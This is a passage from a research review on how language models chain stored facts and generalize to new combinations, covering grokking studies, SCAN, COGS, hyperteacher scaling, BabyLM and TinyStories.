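*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) showed that the score of zero after 2 million steps depends heavily on how the training text presents the facts, not only on the transformer design. Venuto and Venuto used the same kind of eight-layer model in a smaller world of 200 entities with 20 facts each. They added a second copy of every single fact to the usual training set, with a placeholder token that moved the relation to the position it occupies at the end of a two-hop question. No held-back fact appeared in a combination during training. The model eventually mastered the held-back combinations, but it stayed near zero when trained without the extra copies.

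Venuto and Venuto's control experiments narrow down the reason. The model failed when only the held-back facts had extra copies, and partly succeeded when all the familiar facts but only some of the held-back ones had them. When they removed every two-hop example, it failed even on familiar facts. The model apparently needs to see familiar facts both in chains and in the new format before it can chain a held-back fact in that format.

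All these experiments trained the model to predict only the final answer, whereas a language model learns to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026) tested whether this matters in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. They made two separate worlds of 500 entities each, with ten facts per entity. They trained the model on single facts from both worlds but two-hop sentences from only one, then checked whether it could combine facts from the other. This test is on the "new subject" rung of the ladder.

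A standard eight-layer transformer never answered more than 1.2% of these questions correctly. This result means little on its own, because the same model also scored below 32% on new combinations in the world whose chains it had seen. Training included only two combinations per fact in that world, compared with 7.2 in Wang and colleagues' main run.

Zhang and Chen then built a model that runs its layers twice and gives the second run the bridge in the form it would have as an input word. One version reached 99% accuracy when trained only on answers. When trained on every token, its accuracy peaked at an average of 78% over six runs and then declined, ending anywhere from 14% to 86%. During the decline it could still recall both facts. A model can learn to chain facts and later lose the ability, so a single test at the end of training may miss that it once could.

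### Adding new facts to a trained model

A model that has learned the rule for chaining facts should be able to apply it to facts it learns later. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, using models with shared layers that could already answer held-back combinations. This is a different group from the one that built ChronoGPT. They used a world the same size as Wang and colleagues' and trained the models further on 2,000 new facts, 8,000 of the old ones and the combinations of those old facts.

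The rule only partly transferred to new facts. When a question started from a new fact and ended with an old one, the model answered correctly almost as soon as it had learned the new fact, but when the new fact came at the end, the model found the right bridge and then failed to answer correctly. A person who knows that Tobin is Mira's mentor can say where Mira's mentor lives as soon as they hear that Tobin has moved to Brell. The model would need many more examples or another long stretch of training to do the same.

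He and colleagues also trained a model on combinations that placed held-back facts at the end of a chain, always after a familiar fact. Its test scores rose late in training, as in grokking, but the correct bridge did not appear in its middle layers. This model learned the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. Models can therefore reach high accuracy on unseen combinations through different solutions, and new facts help to distinguish them. The evidence from the middle layers is weaker, because the researchers looked for the bridge by converting each internal state into the word it most resembles, a method that would miss a bridge stored in some other form.

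Grokking may be less special than its name suggests. When He and colleagues placed every held-back fact in both positions, always paired with a familiar one, the model reached the same state within 300,000 steps instead of about a million, and it handled new facts in the same way. They conclude that the path for chaining facts forms early, and that the model spends the long wait connecting rarely practised facts to it.

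### What writing the steps down changes

A model that writes down the intermediate answer first can treat a two-hop question as two single-fact lookups. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps by training pairs of identical 12-layer models on invented worlds of 1,000 entities. One model in each pair learned to give only the answer, and the other learned to write the intermediate steps as well. Both saw single facts about every entity, but 10% of the entities never appeared in a training question that required combining facts. The test questions used only those entities.

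| Task | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest or lowest of three entities | 91% | 96% |
| Sort three entities | 18% | 92% |
| Sort four entities | 4% | 83% |
| Chain two facts | 0% | 100% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% |

The rise from 0% to 100% took only about 3,000 training steps, but it required little generalization. Each written step repeats a single fact from the training set, so the model has to generalize only the routine of passing one result to the next lookup. In the last task, writing made the facts available, and the model listed the candidates for each condition correctly 93% of the time, but it could not pick out the entity common to both lists.

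The written steps were also unreliable evidence of how the models reached their answers. Partway through training on comparison and sorting, the models often gave the right answer after writing wrong steps. The gap between answer accuracy and step accuracy grew and then closed during training, and it was larger for harder problems. Nwadike and colleagues' definition of reasoning would be hard to apply to a model at that stage, because it depends on the steps that produce an answer.

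### When a model can use a fact it has stored

To combine two facts, a model must be able to retrieve each one. Allen-Zhu and his co-authors study retrieval in a series of papers on models trained from scratch with generated data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography for each person. The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on all the biographies, trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on the same questions about the other half.

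With one biography per person, the model could complete the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A larger model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the text. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and shuffled sentences, accuracy was 96.6%.

The difference came from which earlier text the model had linked each fact to. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small classifiers, called probes, to read facts from the model's internal states. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only just before the employer's name appeared in the text. The model had apparently learned something like "born on 2 October 1996, studied at MIT, so works at Meta", which doesn't help it answer a question that gives only the name. When it had trained on five varied biographies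 per person, the probe could identify all six facts as soon as the model had read the person's name.

The test questions are on the paraphrase rung of the ladder, the second lowest, because the corpus contains the answers in slightly different words. Models can therefore fail even on that rung, and a wrong answer to a two-hop question is evidence about chaining only if the model can answer each part separately. The result also makes leaks in dated models harder to find, because a later fact that appears once, in one wording, might affect how a model completes a sentence without ever surfacing when someone asks about it directly.

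Training order matters as well. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions with the biographies from the start, the model needed only one biography per person to reach 86.6% accuracy. It first learned the facts about people whose questions it had seen, and only later began to connect the questions with the other people's biographies.

### Longer problems than any in training

Invented arithmetic problems allow a similar test of procedures. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses generated school-style word problems about quantities that depend on one another. For example, each dance studio might have 17 daypacks and each film studio 13 messenger bags, and a school might have as many film studios as the sum of those two numbers. All arithmetic is modulo 23 (only the remainder after division by 23 is kept), so the school has 7 film studios rather than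 30. This keeps the numbers small, so mistakes come mostly from choosing the wrong steps.

Ye and colleagues used different solution templates for training and testing, where a template is the pattern left after removing names and numbers. Problems with 21 operations have at least 90 trillion templates, far more than a model with about 100 million parameters could store. They trained the model on problems with up to 21 operations, along with written solutions, then tested it on longer ones. A program checked every step as well as the answer.

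| Operations in the problem | 21 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved correctly | 99.5% | 96.0% | 94.1% | 91.0% | 88.5% | 84.3% |

The model's ability to solve problems with 28 operations is strong evidence against template memorization, since it had seen no problems of that length in training and so none of their templates. But it becomes less reliable as problems get longer. If it made errors at the same rate per operation as on problems with 21 operations, it would solve about 99.2% of problems with 32. Its actual error rate on those problems is about 20 times the 0.8% this implies. Part of the drop may be due to text length, because Ye and colleagues trained the model on stretches of 1,024 tokens and allowed up to 2,048 in testing.

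The model also planned ahead to some degree. Its solutions almost never included a calculation that the answer didn't need, and probes could identify which quantities it would need before it wrote the first step. The number of layers mattered more than the number of parameters. On problems with 28 operations, a 4-layer model solved 46.3%, while a 20-layer model with about half as many parameters solved 97.0%. Ye and colleagues suggest that working out which quantities depend on which takes several layers of computation, even when the model writes out its solution. A small model may therefore fail because it has too few layers as well as too few parameters.

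All the test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, so the experiment tests only whether the model can handle new values, though in much harder problems. It doesn't show how the model would do on problems the generator doesn't produce, such as one about pumps and tanks.

### From fictional people to real questions

In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice in invented worlds also helps a model with real text. They used small models that had already learned from web text. Their main training set came from PhantomWiki, a program that invents groups of 25 people and writes an encyclopedia-style article about each person. A question might ask for the nephew of a friend of the person who likes birdwatching. The prompt contained all 25 articles, so the models had to find and combine facts in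 the articles instead of recalling them. The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning on 10,000 such questions and based the reward only on the final answer.

Kabra and colleagues then tested the models on five benchmarks that require combining facts from several real or rewritten passages. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved its F1 score, which measures how closely its answers match the correct ones, by 56% to 131%. These gains are relative to low starting scores. On the MuSiQue benchmark it started at 0.14 out of 1, so doubling its score would bring it only to 0.28. Larger models gained less, and training on real questions still worked better.

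Training on invented arithmetic also helped, even though the problems don't resemble questions about real people and places. After reinforcement learning on word problems, Qwen3-0.6B rose from 0.36 to 0.48 on HotpotQA, one of the real benchmarks, and Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 to 0.67. When trained to imitate worked solutions to the same problems instead, they scored 0.40 and 0.58. In Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' programming experiment, reinforcement learning also carried over to unfamiliar problems better than imitation did.

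Since the fictional worlds share no facts with the benchmarks, the training can't have taught the models the answers. Another possible explanation for the gains is that the models only learned the expected answer format. Kabra and colleagues tested this by rewarding the models only for putting their answers between the right markers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on HotpotQA rose from 0.02 to 0.43, so much of its gain came from formatting. The same reward changed Qwen3-0.6B's scores on three benchmarks by no more than 0.03, so formatting explains little of its improvement.

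The training is less likely to have made the models better at using what they remembered from Wikipedia, because they also improved on a benchmark with altered facts and on fictional worlds they had not seen. But the models might have already learned from web text how to chain facts, with the new training only making them do so more often. Kabra and colleagues conclude that models "can develop knowledge composition from synthetic data alone". "Alone" overstates the result, because the models had already been trained on much of the web.

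The models may also have learned a simpler habit, such as consulting the supplied passages before answering. That would raise scores on all five benchmarks without any improvement in chaining. Testing the models on real questions that need only one fact would help distinguish the two explanations, because a reading habit should improve those scores about as much. Repeating the experiment on a model pretrained only on a sealed corpus would test whether the gains depend on pretraining on web text.

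### Whether invented worlds are too simple

Natural text is much messier than any of these worlds. In most of the two-hop experiments, each entity is a single token, every fact has the same form, and all relations are random. In natural text, names are ambiguous, facts are embedded in long sentences, and many words can express the same relation. A procedure that works on a few thousand uniform triples may fail under any of these conditions.

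Wang and colleagues accept that their setting is far from practical use, but argue that a solid result in a controlled setting is worth more than a claim about realistic models that nobody can check. They also relaxed one simplification by giving entities two-part names, with many entities sharing a first or last name, and grokking still occurred, though later. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their mixed training with biographies written by the language model Llama, and accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 77.7%. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-4 made the same kinds of mistakes as their small models, such as trying to calculate a quantity before its inputs were ready.

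Their reply is convincing when the claim is that a model can do something. If a small transformer solves problems of 28 operations after seeing none longer than 21, then transformers can do more than fill in templates, even if the problems are artificial. The reply is much less convincing when the claim is that a model can't do something. Adding a placeholder token and an extra copy of each fact was enough to turn Venuto and Venuto's failure into a success, and ordinary text may provide similar variety because it repeats important facts in many positions and wordings. Zhang and Chen's result suggests that ordinary language-model training can also make a model worse, since moving one step closer to it made a successful model unstable.

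The lack of realism also has an advantage. In real text, facts about related people tend to agree, so a model could guess that Mira's mentor was born in Mira's country and often be right without looking up the mentor. When the links are random, that guess does no better than chance.

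## New combinations of known parts

Chaining two facts is one case of compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of parts that appeared separately in training. For example, a model trained on the commands "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" should be able to carry out the new command "jump twice" if it has learned what "twice" does. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks would not do this reliably, because they learn only associations.

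### SCAN and "jump twice"

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Lake and Baroni turned this thought experiment into SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. Each command has one correct sequence of actions. For "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the model must turn left twice, jump once and walk three times. They trained small recurrent networks, a common design before transformers, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. The networks were trained on nothing else, so SCAN works as a very small sealed corpus.

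| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| All that need up to 22 actions | All that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, plus all commands without it | Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, plus all commands without it | Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

The last two rows differ because turning left also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", while jumping occurs only in the answer to "jump". When Lake and Baroni added a few combinations with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the others rose to 38% with 8 examples, 78% with 16 and 88% with 32. They concluded that the networks generalize powerfully but do not extract rules, which may explain why the networks need so much data.

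The "jump" test is harsher than it looks because, as Lake and Baroni acknowledge, nothing in the training set shows that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking, which a person knows from English. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) used commands such as "jump around right", whose words had all appeared in other combinations, and found considerable generalization. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), however, those networks did not learn compositionally, and convolutional networks did better on SCAN but made unsystematic errors.

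Arkil Patel and colleagues showed in 2022 that standard networks could score almost perfectly on the "jump" test after simple changes to the training set, such as adding more verbs. Denny Zhou and colleagues prompted a large OpenAI model to break each command into smaller ones, and it scored at least 99% on every SCAN split. Its training data included much of the web, where SCAN had been public for years, so its score is weaker evidence about reasoning than Patel's result.

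### Sentences, queries and multiplication

COGS, a 2020 benchmark by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, moved the question closer to ordinary language. A model must translate English sentences into logical formulas, and a noun that appeared only as a subject in training may appear as an object in the test. Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences but only 16% to 35% on new combinations. A year later, Róbert Csordás and colleagues raised a transformer's score on the new combinations from 35% to 81% by changing basic settings, including how the model encodes word positions and when training stops, so much of the original failure came from those settings.

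Daniel Keysers and colleagues at Google built CFQ, which tests whether a model can turn questions about films into database queries. They split the data so that the training and test sets contain the same parts in similar proportions but combine them as differently as possible. Networks that scored above 95% on a random split scored below 20% on these splits. Andrew Drozdov and colleagues later set a new best score by prompting a large pretrained model using only 1% of the training data, though its pretraining leaves the same doubt as with SCAN.

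In 2023 Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Nature* with a method called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a small transformer on many made-up languages. In each one, the network saw a few examples and then had to interpret new combinations. Word meanings changed from one language to the next, so memorizing them did not help. On a test with invented words, people and the network each gave the expected answer about 80% of the time. Lake and Baroni concluded that a standard network can learn to generalize systematically if it practises doing so. The method still failed on SCAN's longer sequences and on COGS sentences with new structures, neither of which the training had covered.

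*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, tested large models on problems such as multiplying numbers with several digits. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and almost none with five digits. After extra training on multiplication, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match fragments of calculations they have seen. A year later, Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a far weaker model, to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. They first trained it to write out the steps, then gradually removed the steps from the training examples. The 2023 models may still have been matching fragments, but their failure was not a limit of the transformer design.

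### Ten shapes and ten colours

In most of these cases, changing the training examples turned a failure into at least a partial success, even when the number of examples stayed similar. To see why, suppose ten shapes come in ten colours, and each coloured shape's price is the price of its shape plus the price of its colour. A model trains on 1,000 price labels covering 20 of the 100 combinations, with 50 labels for each.

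| The 20 combinations in training | How often each shape and colour appears | Unseen prices the model could work out |
|---|---|---|
| Two shapes, each in all ten colours | Eight shapes never appear | 0 of 80 |
| Five blocks: shapes 1 and 2 in colours 1 and 2, shapes 3 and 4 in colours 3 and 4, and so on | Each in two combinations | 0 of 80 |
| A staircase: shape 1 in colours 1 and 2, shape 2 in colours 2 and 3, and so on to shape 10 in colours 10 and 1 | Each in two combinations | 80 of 80 |

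The blocks don't determine the price of every unseen combination, even though every shape and colour appears in training. If shapes 1 and 2 cost a shilling more and colours 1 and 2 a shilling less, every training price stays the same, but shape 1 in colour 3 costs a shilling more. On the staircase, shapes 1 and 2 both appear in colour 2, so we can work out the difference between their prices. Shapes 2 and 3 both appear in colour 3, and so on through the whole grid. This works only if the learner assumes that each price is the sum of a price for the shape and a price for the colour. Without that assumption, an unseen combination could have any price.

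### Scaling the number of tasks

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, asked whether an ordinary network needs any special design to combine known parts. Their main family of tasks, called the hyperteacher, has M modules, each a 16-by-16 table of random weights. A task picks up to K modules and mixes them in set strengths, and the mixture becomes a small network that turns 16 input numbers into 16 outputs:

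y = Ω · ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M) x)

Here x is the input, Θ₁ to Θ_M are the modules, and Ω is a final table of weights shared by all tasks. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z specifies the task, with zero for each unused module and a number between 0.5 and 1 for each of the others. A plain feedforward network, the student, receives x and some description of z, and learns to produce y.

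Choosing 6 of 32 modules gives 906,192 possible combinations before the strengths vary. Redhardt and colleagues varied the number of modules, the number per task, the share of tasks withheld from training and the size of the student. Larger students did better on withheld tasks, as did students trained on larger task families. The number of training tasks a student needed rose much more slowly than the total number of tasks, and in the largest families it could do well after training on 1% of the tasks or less. The researchers proved that a standard network can approximate any hyperteacher with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while memorizing every task would take exponentially more. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a solution.

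The result depends on which tasks the student sees. The student failed when training left out every task that used one particular module. It also did badly when the modules formed two groups that never mixed in training, because different hyperteachers can then agree on every training task. The blocks in the price example fail for the same reason. Having a few very common modules did no harm, but having a few rare ones did, probably because the student can memorize the few tasks that contain them. The claim that scale suffices therefore holds only if the training tasks cover the modules and their combinations well enough, which researchers can check only when they know how the tasks are built. Redhardt and colleagues note that nobody knows this for most real data.

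### Reading the parts inside the network

If a network solves new tasks by combining parts, its internal state should contain those parts. Redhardt and colleagues tested this by training a linear decoder, which computes a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, to recover the recipe z on withheld tasks. When the student generalized well, the decoder's R² was between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

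In the most informative case, a student received only a few worked examples of each task instead of its recipe. Linear decoders for the recipe scored −0.23 when applied to those examples and 0.90 when applied to the student's third layer, so the student had worked out the recipe. Some students that received the recipe directly failed on new tasks, and the recipe was hard to recover from their deeper layers.

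Redhardt and colleagues prove that some of this is unavoidable, since a model that solves most new tasks must have received enough information to identify the recipe. The evidence that the recipe appears in such a simple, linear form comes from experiments. This finding also held loosely in four image generators, where prompts such as "a panda with melon as eyes" succeeded more often when a decoder could recover the parts. These are correlations, so they don't show that the linear form causes the success. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) proposes a related measure of how closely a model's internal states follow the structure of an expression, but so far the measure has been applied only to small transformers on synthetic data.

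### More pictures or more combinations

The scaling result seems to conflict with *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), in which Uselis, Dittadi and Oh trained image-recognition networks from scratch to name two properties of a picture, such as its colour and shape. They then tested the networks on combinations that never appeared in training. Quadrupling the number of training pictures barely helped, and accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% on unseen combinations.

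In that experiment, however, each property had three values and each value appeared in only one pair, which is the block layout with blocks of a single cell. It was as if every red object were a square, every blue one a circle and every green one a triangle. A model could not have learned from any number of such pictures whether "square" refers to the shape or the colour.

Uselis and colleagues' experiments on variety are more informative. With the amount of data fixed, accuracy on unseen pairs was close to chance when training covered less than a tenth of the possible pairs. It reached 60% to 80% at moderate coverage, and passed 90% on most datasets only when training covered more than three-quarters of the pairs. These figures overstate accuracy because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its test score.

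Redhardt and colleagues added new tasks, which fills more cells of the grid, while Uselis and colleagues added pictures to cells that already had some. Both results fit the view that covering more combinations matters and that adding examples of the same ones does little. The results still differ on how much coverage a network needs, partly because the shares are of grids of very different sizes. One percent of a million tasks is 10,000 tasks, while three-quarters of a ten-by-ten grid is 75 pairs. The image networks also had to discover from pixels what the parts were.

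Uselis and colleagues also found that well-trained networks represent a picture roughly as the sum of a colour part and a shape part. They proved that when the sum is exact, seeing two combinations per value can be enough for a network to handle all the rest. When they tested this on large pretrained vision models, CLIP and DINOv2 passed 90% on some properties, such as colour and background, but did much worse on others.

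### Pattern matching as substitution

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define coverage exactly in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Tobin, as before, is both Mira's mentor and Ivo's uncle. If training questions show that "Mira's mentor" and "Ivo's uncle" have the same birthplace and employer, a learner can treat the two phrases as interchangeable. When it later reads which school Mira's mentor attended, it can answer the same question about Ivo's uncle without any notion of Tobin. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as this kind of substitution. The coverage of a training set is everything a learner can reach from its examples through chains of such substitutions. They use k for the number of shared questions a learner needs before it accepts a substitution.

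The training sets in these experiments contained only combined questions, whereas those in the grokking experiments also included the single facts. In the two-hop task, a small transformer learned test questions early if the training data supported them well, and late or not at all if it supported them poorly. Although one shared question could in principle allow a swap, it rarely did.

They also proved how much data the two-hop task takes. Suppose there are n possible words in each position, so there are n² phrases like "Mira's mentor" and n³ questions, of which training contains N. A rough count gives the same result as their proof:

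1. Each question is in the training set with probability N/n³, so two phrases for the same person share about n × (N/n³)² = N²/n⁵ training questions.
2. When that number is small, the chance that they share at least k is roughly (N²/n⁵)ᵏ.
3. About n phrases point to each person, so a phrase has about n × (N²/n⁵)ᵏ accepted swaps.
4. Joining all the phrases for one person into a single chain takes at least about one swap per phrase, which means that N must be at least about n raised to the power 2.5 − 0.5/k.

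The theoretical exponent relating the data needed to vocabulary size is 2 for k = 1, 2.25 for k = 2, and never reaches 2.5. The measured exponent was 2.26, which means that doubling the vocabulary multiplies the data needed by about 4.8, while the number of possible questions grows eightfold. The exponent stayed about the same when the model grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so the larger model's data needs grew about as fast. Chang and colleagues connect this with CFQ, where seeing a part in varied contexts mattered more than the size of the dataset.

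Combining known facts can be harder when a question depends on the same person or item twice. "Where was Mira's mentor born?" depends on Mira only through the mentor, but "How far does Mira live from Mira's mentor?" also depends on where Mira lives. If Ivo has the same mentor, replacing Mira with Ivo leaves the first answer unchanged but can change the second. On an abstract task with the second structure, models failed even when training contained about 50,000 of roughly 61,000 possible questions. Very long training brought accuracy to 96%, but the model had stored a separate version of each intermediate answer for every starting point. Writing out the intermediate answer helped but didn't solve the problem.

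### When a new combination is not new

A test can also make a model look better than it is, because two different combinations may give the same result. For example, sorting the letters of a word and then taking the most frequent one gives the same result as taking the most frequent letter and then sorting. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) checked how often this explains success, using small transformers they trained to apply sequences of simple text operations and give only the final output.

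Accuracy was 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in the training set and 4% when none did. With six random letter-substitution tables, where no two sequences do the same thing, accuracy was exactly zero. Models that wrote out each intermediate result were close to perfect on all of these tests, but their accuracy also fell when operations appeared in positions, or in sequences of lengths, that training had rarely covered.

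The size of the gap depends on what counts as equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues treated two sequences as equivalent if they agreed on as little as 1% of inputs. Requiring agreement on 95% narrowed the gap to 84% against 91%. They attribute the narrowing to partial equivalents that the stricter rule misses. They also found the effect in Llama 3, a large pretrained model. Extra training on predicting program outputs helped it mostly with functions for which it had seen another implementation. They argue that a test item should count as new only if the whole combination does something that no training combination does. On the ladder of test questions, a sequence with an equivalent in training is closer to a paraphrase than to a new problem.

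### Sixteen robot tasks instead of sixty-four

A small set of training tasks can give good coverage if the designer knows which parts affect one another. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. They chose 16 training tasks so that every pairing of object with container, object with button, and container with button occurred exactly once. The robot then succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 tasks. A robot trained on all 64 with the same total number of demonstrations succeeded on 78.6%.

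A poorly chosen set of training tasks did far worse. After training on just four tasks, which together used every object, container and button once, the robot's success rate on the other tasks was 0.4%. One further demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised it to 54.7%. Those tasks were no longer unseen, but one example of each is too little to teach the movements from nothing, so the robot probably already had the skills and only had to learn which instructions went with which skills.

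Covering pairs was enough because the three steps were independent. When Wang and colleagues required the robot to put two objects in different containers without telling it where to put the first, success depended on covering the pairs that the rule linked.

### Does success that depends on coverage count as reasoning?

There is a good case that substitution counts as reasoning, since a model that works out the 80 missing prices from the staircase meets the definition used for sealed corpora. Some dependence on coverage is logically unavoidable, because nobody could price shape 1 in colour 3 from the blocks. Substitution also doesn't need many more examples than the minimum. Any learner of the two-hop task has to see each of the n² phrases at least once, so it needs at least n² examples. The measured exponent of 2.26 raises that by a factor of only about 2.8 when n is 50, ignoring constants.

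The case against these models having learned rules rests on how they behave within coverage. Someone who has grasped a rule applies it equally well to every case, but the models of Chang and colleagues did better on questions with more supporting examples, and Lake and Baroni's networks needed dozens of examples to combine one new verb with known words. A rule should also work when a person matters twice in the same question, and substitution fails there. The chance accuracy that Chang and colleagues report outside coverage is weaker evidence than it looks, because those test questions depended on random facts that never appeared in training, so reasoning could not have answered them.

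Training on many parts of one kind can also make the next part of that kind easier to learn. A model that learns each verb's substitutions separately should need about as many examples for its fiftieth verb as for its fourth, while one that has learned what verbs have in common should need fewer each time, and eventually just the verb on its own. Patel and colleagues' success with "jump" after training on more verbs suggests that models can learn what verbs have in common, at least in a language of a few dozen words.

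## What very small training sets can teach

Children learn a language from many more words than a test like SCAN contains, but far fewer than a large model is trained on. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate that children need fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many.

### The BabyLM challenge

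Since 2023, the yearly BabyLM challenge has invited research teams to train the best model they can on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers supply a corpus, but teams may choose their own text. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), the 100-million-word version of the corpus held about 29 million words of recorded conversations with children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles and 15 million from Wikipedia's simple-English edition. The rest was adult conversation. Since 2025, teams may train on their text at most ten times, so a model in the 100-million-word track can train on up to a billion words, counting repeats.

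The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is correct and the other contains a small error, as in "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Other tests cover everyday knowledge and keeping track of objects. The challenge tests language understanding with GLUE and SuperGLUE, whose tasks include judging whether one sentence follows from another. The organisers hoped to run these tasks by prompting alone, but models trained on so little text did not reliably learn from prompts. The attention patterns required for in-context learning seem to form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Models therefore still get extra training on each GLUE task.

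### Grammar comes early

Small models do best on grammar. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, report that the strongest model scored 81% on the grammar benchmark BLiMP after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. An individual human judge scores a little under 90%. Most of the learning therefore happens within the first 10 million words.

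The 10-million-word results from 2026 show how little else such models learn. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) compares its own model, which has 12 million parameters, with the organisers' GPT-2 baseline, which has 124 million:

| Test | What the model must do | Guessing | GPT-2 baseline | Looped GPT-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Prefer the grammatical sentence | 50% | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| EWoK | Prefer the sensible version of an everyday scene | 50% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
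| COMPS | Judge which properties a thing has, including made-up things that belong to a known category | 50% | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| Entity Tracking | Say what is in a box after several moves, from five options | 20% | 19.1% | 15.8% |

EWoK and COMPS need facts that a 10-million-word corpus may not contain, so low scores there are weak evidence about reasoning. In Entity Tracking, the prompt states every move, so a model could answer by following the moves without knowing anything about the world.

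Scores on Entity Tracking are erratic. In the 2025 round, some models started well, got worse and then recovered as they trained on more text. More text also helps with some other skills, such as forming the past tense of invented verbs. Models made no progress on this for the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to improve. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the models may have moved from memorizing to generalizing, but they have not tested this.

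Small models also remain weak at some parts of grammar. A speaker turns "The boy who is hungry can swim" into a question by moving "can", the main clause's auxiliary verb, to the front. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, gives "Is the boy who hungry can swim?" Short questions such as "Can the boy swim?" fit both rules, so most of what a child hears doesn't distinguish them. Children still learn the right one. Bazin and colleagues found that small models hardly beat chance on tests of question formation, whether they had read 10 million words or 50 million. Another team's models, trained only on conversations with children, also failed to follow the main-clause rule.

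This looks like a case where small models pick up common word patterns without the rule behind them. But a model's design matters as well as its training text. ELC-BERT, which sees the words on both sides of a gap, scored 80% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, while a GPT-2 model scored 75% after 100 million. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) describes transformers in which some attention heads pass on relations between words. At 10 million words, these models beat matched standard transformers on BLiMP, with some of the largest gains on subject-verb agreement. A failure by one design is therefore weak evidence that the text lacks what a learner needs.

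### The same number of words from an encyclopedia

The kind of text a model is trained on affects which skills it learns. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained matching models on the BabyLM corpus and on the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, with 10 million or 37 million words from each. The average *Britannica* article in the smaller set has 1,089 words, while the average BabyLM document has fewer than nine.

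Models trained on the BabyLM text did better on grammar than models trained on *Britannica* in all 20 comparisons, but worse on Entity Tracking in 18 of them. In one pair of 58-million-parameter models, each trained on 10 million words, the BabyLM model scored about 8 points higher on BLiMP, a grammar test, and the *Britannica* model scored about 20 points higher on Entity Tracking. Long articles that stay on one subject may give a model more practice at carrying information forward, but Vaira and colleagues compared whole corpora, so differences in sentence length, vocabulary or subject could also have contributed.

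The Entity Tracking result is also less stable than the grammar result. When Vaira and colleagues retrained one of the simpler models from a different random start, a 3-point lead for *Britannica* became a 6-point lead for BabyLM. The experiment is strong evidence that a single grammar score gives only a partial ranking of training texts, but weaker evidence about how much an encyclopedia helps with tracking.

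### Stories for three-year-olds

In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li, then at Microsoft Research, built a training set in much simpler language than *Britannica*'s. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about two million short stories, called TinyStories, in words that a three- or four-year-old would understand. To vary the plots, they asked for each story to include three randomly chosen words, and often a feature such as dialogue or a sad ending.

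Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write several fluent, consistent paragraphs, which the much larger GPT-2 XL often failed to do. Eldan and Li had each model complete about 50 story openings that people had written for the test, and GPT-4 graded the results for grammar, creativity and consistency. As in BabyLM, grammar developed first, and consistency needed larger models.

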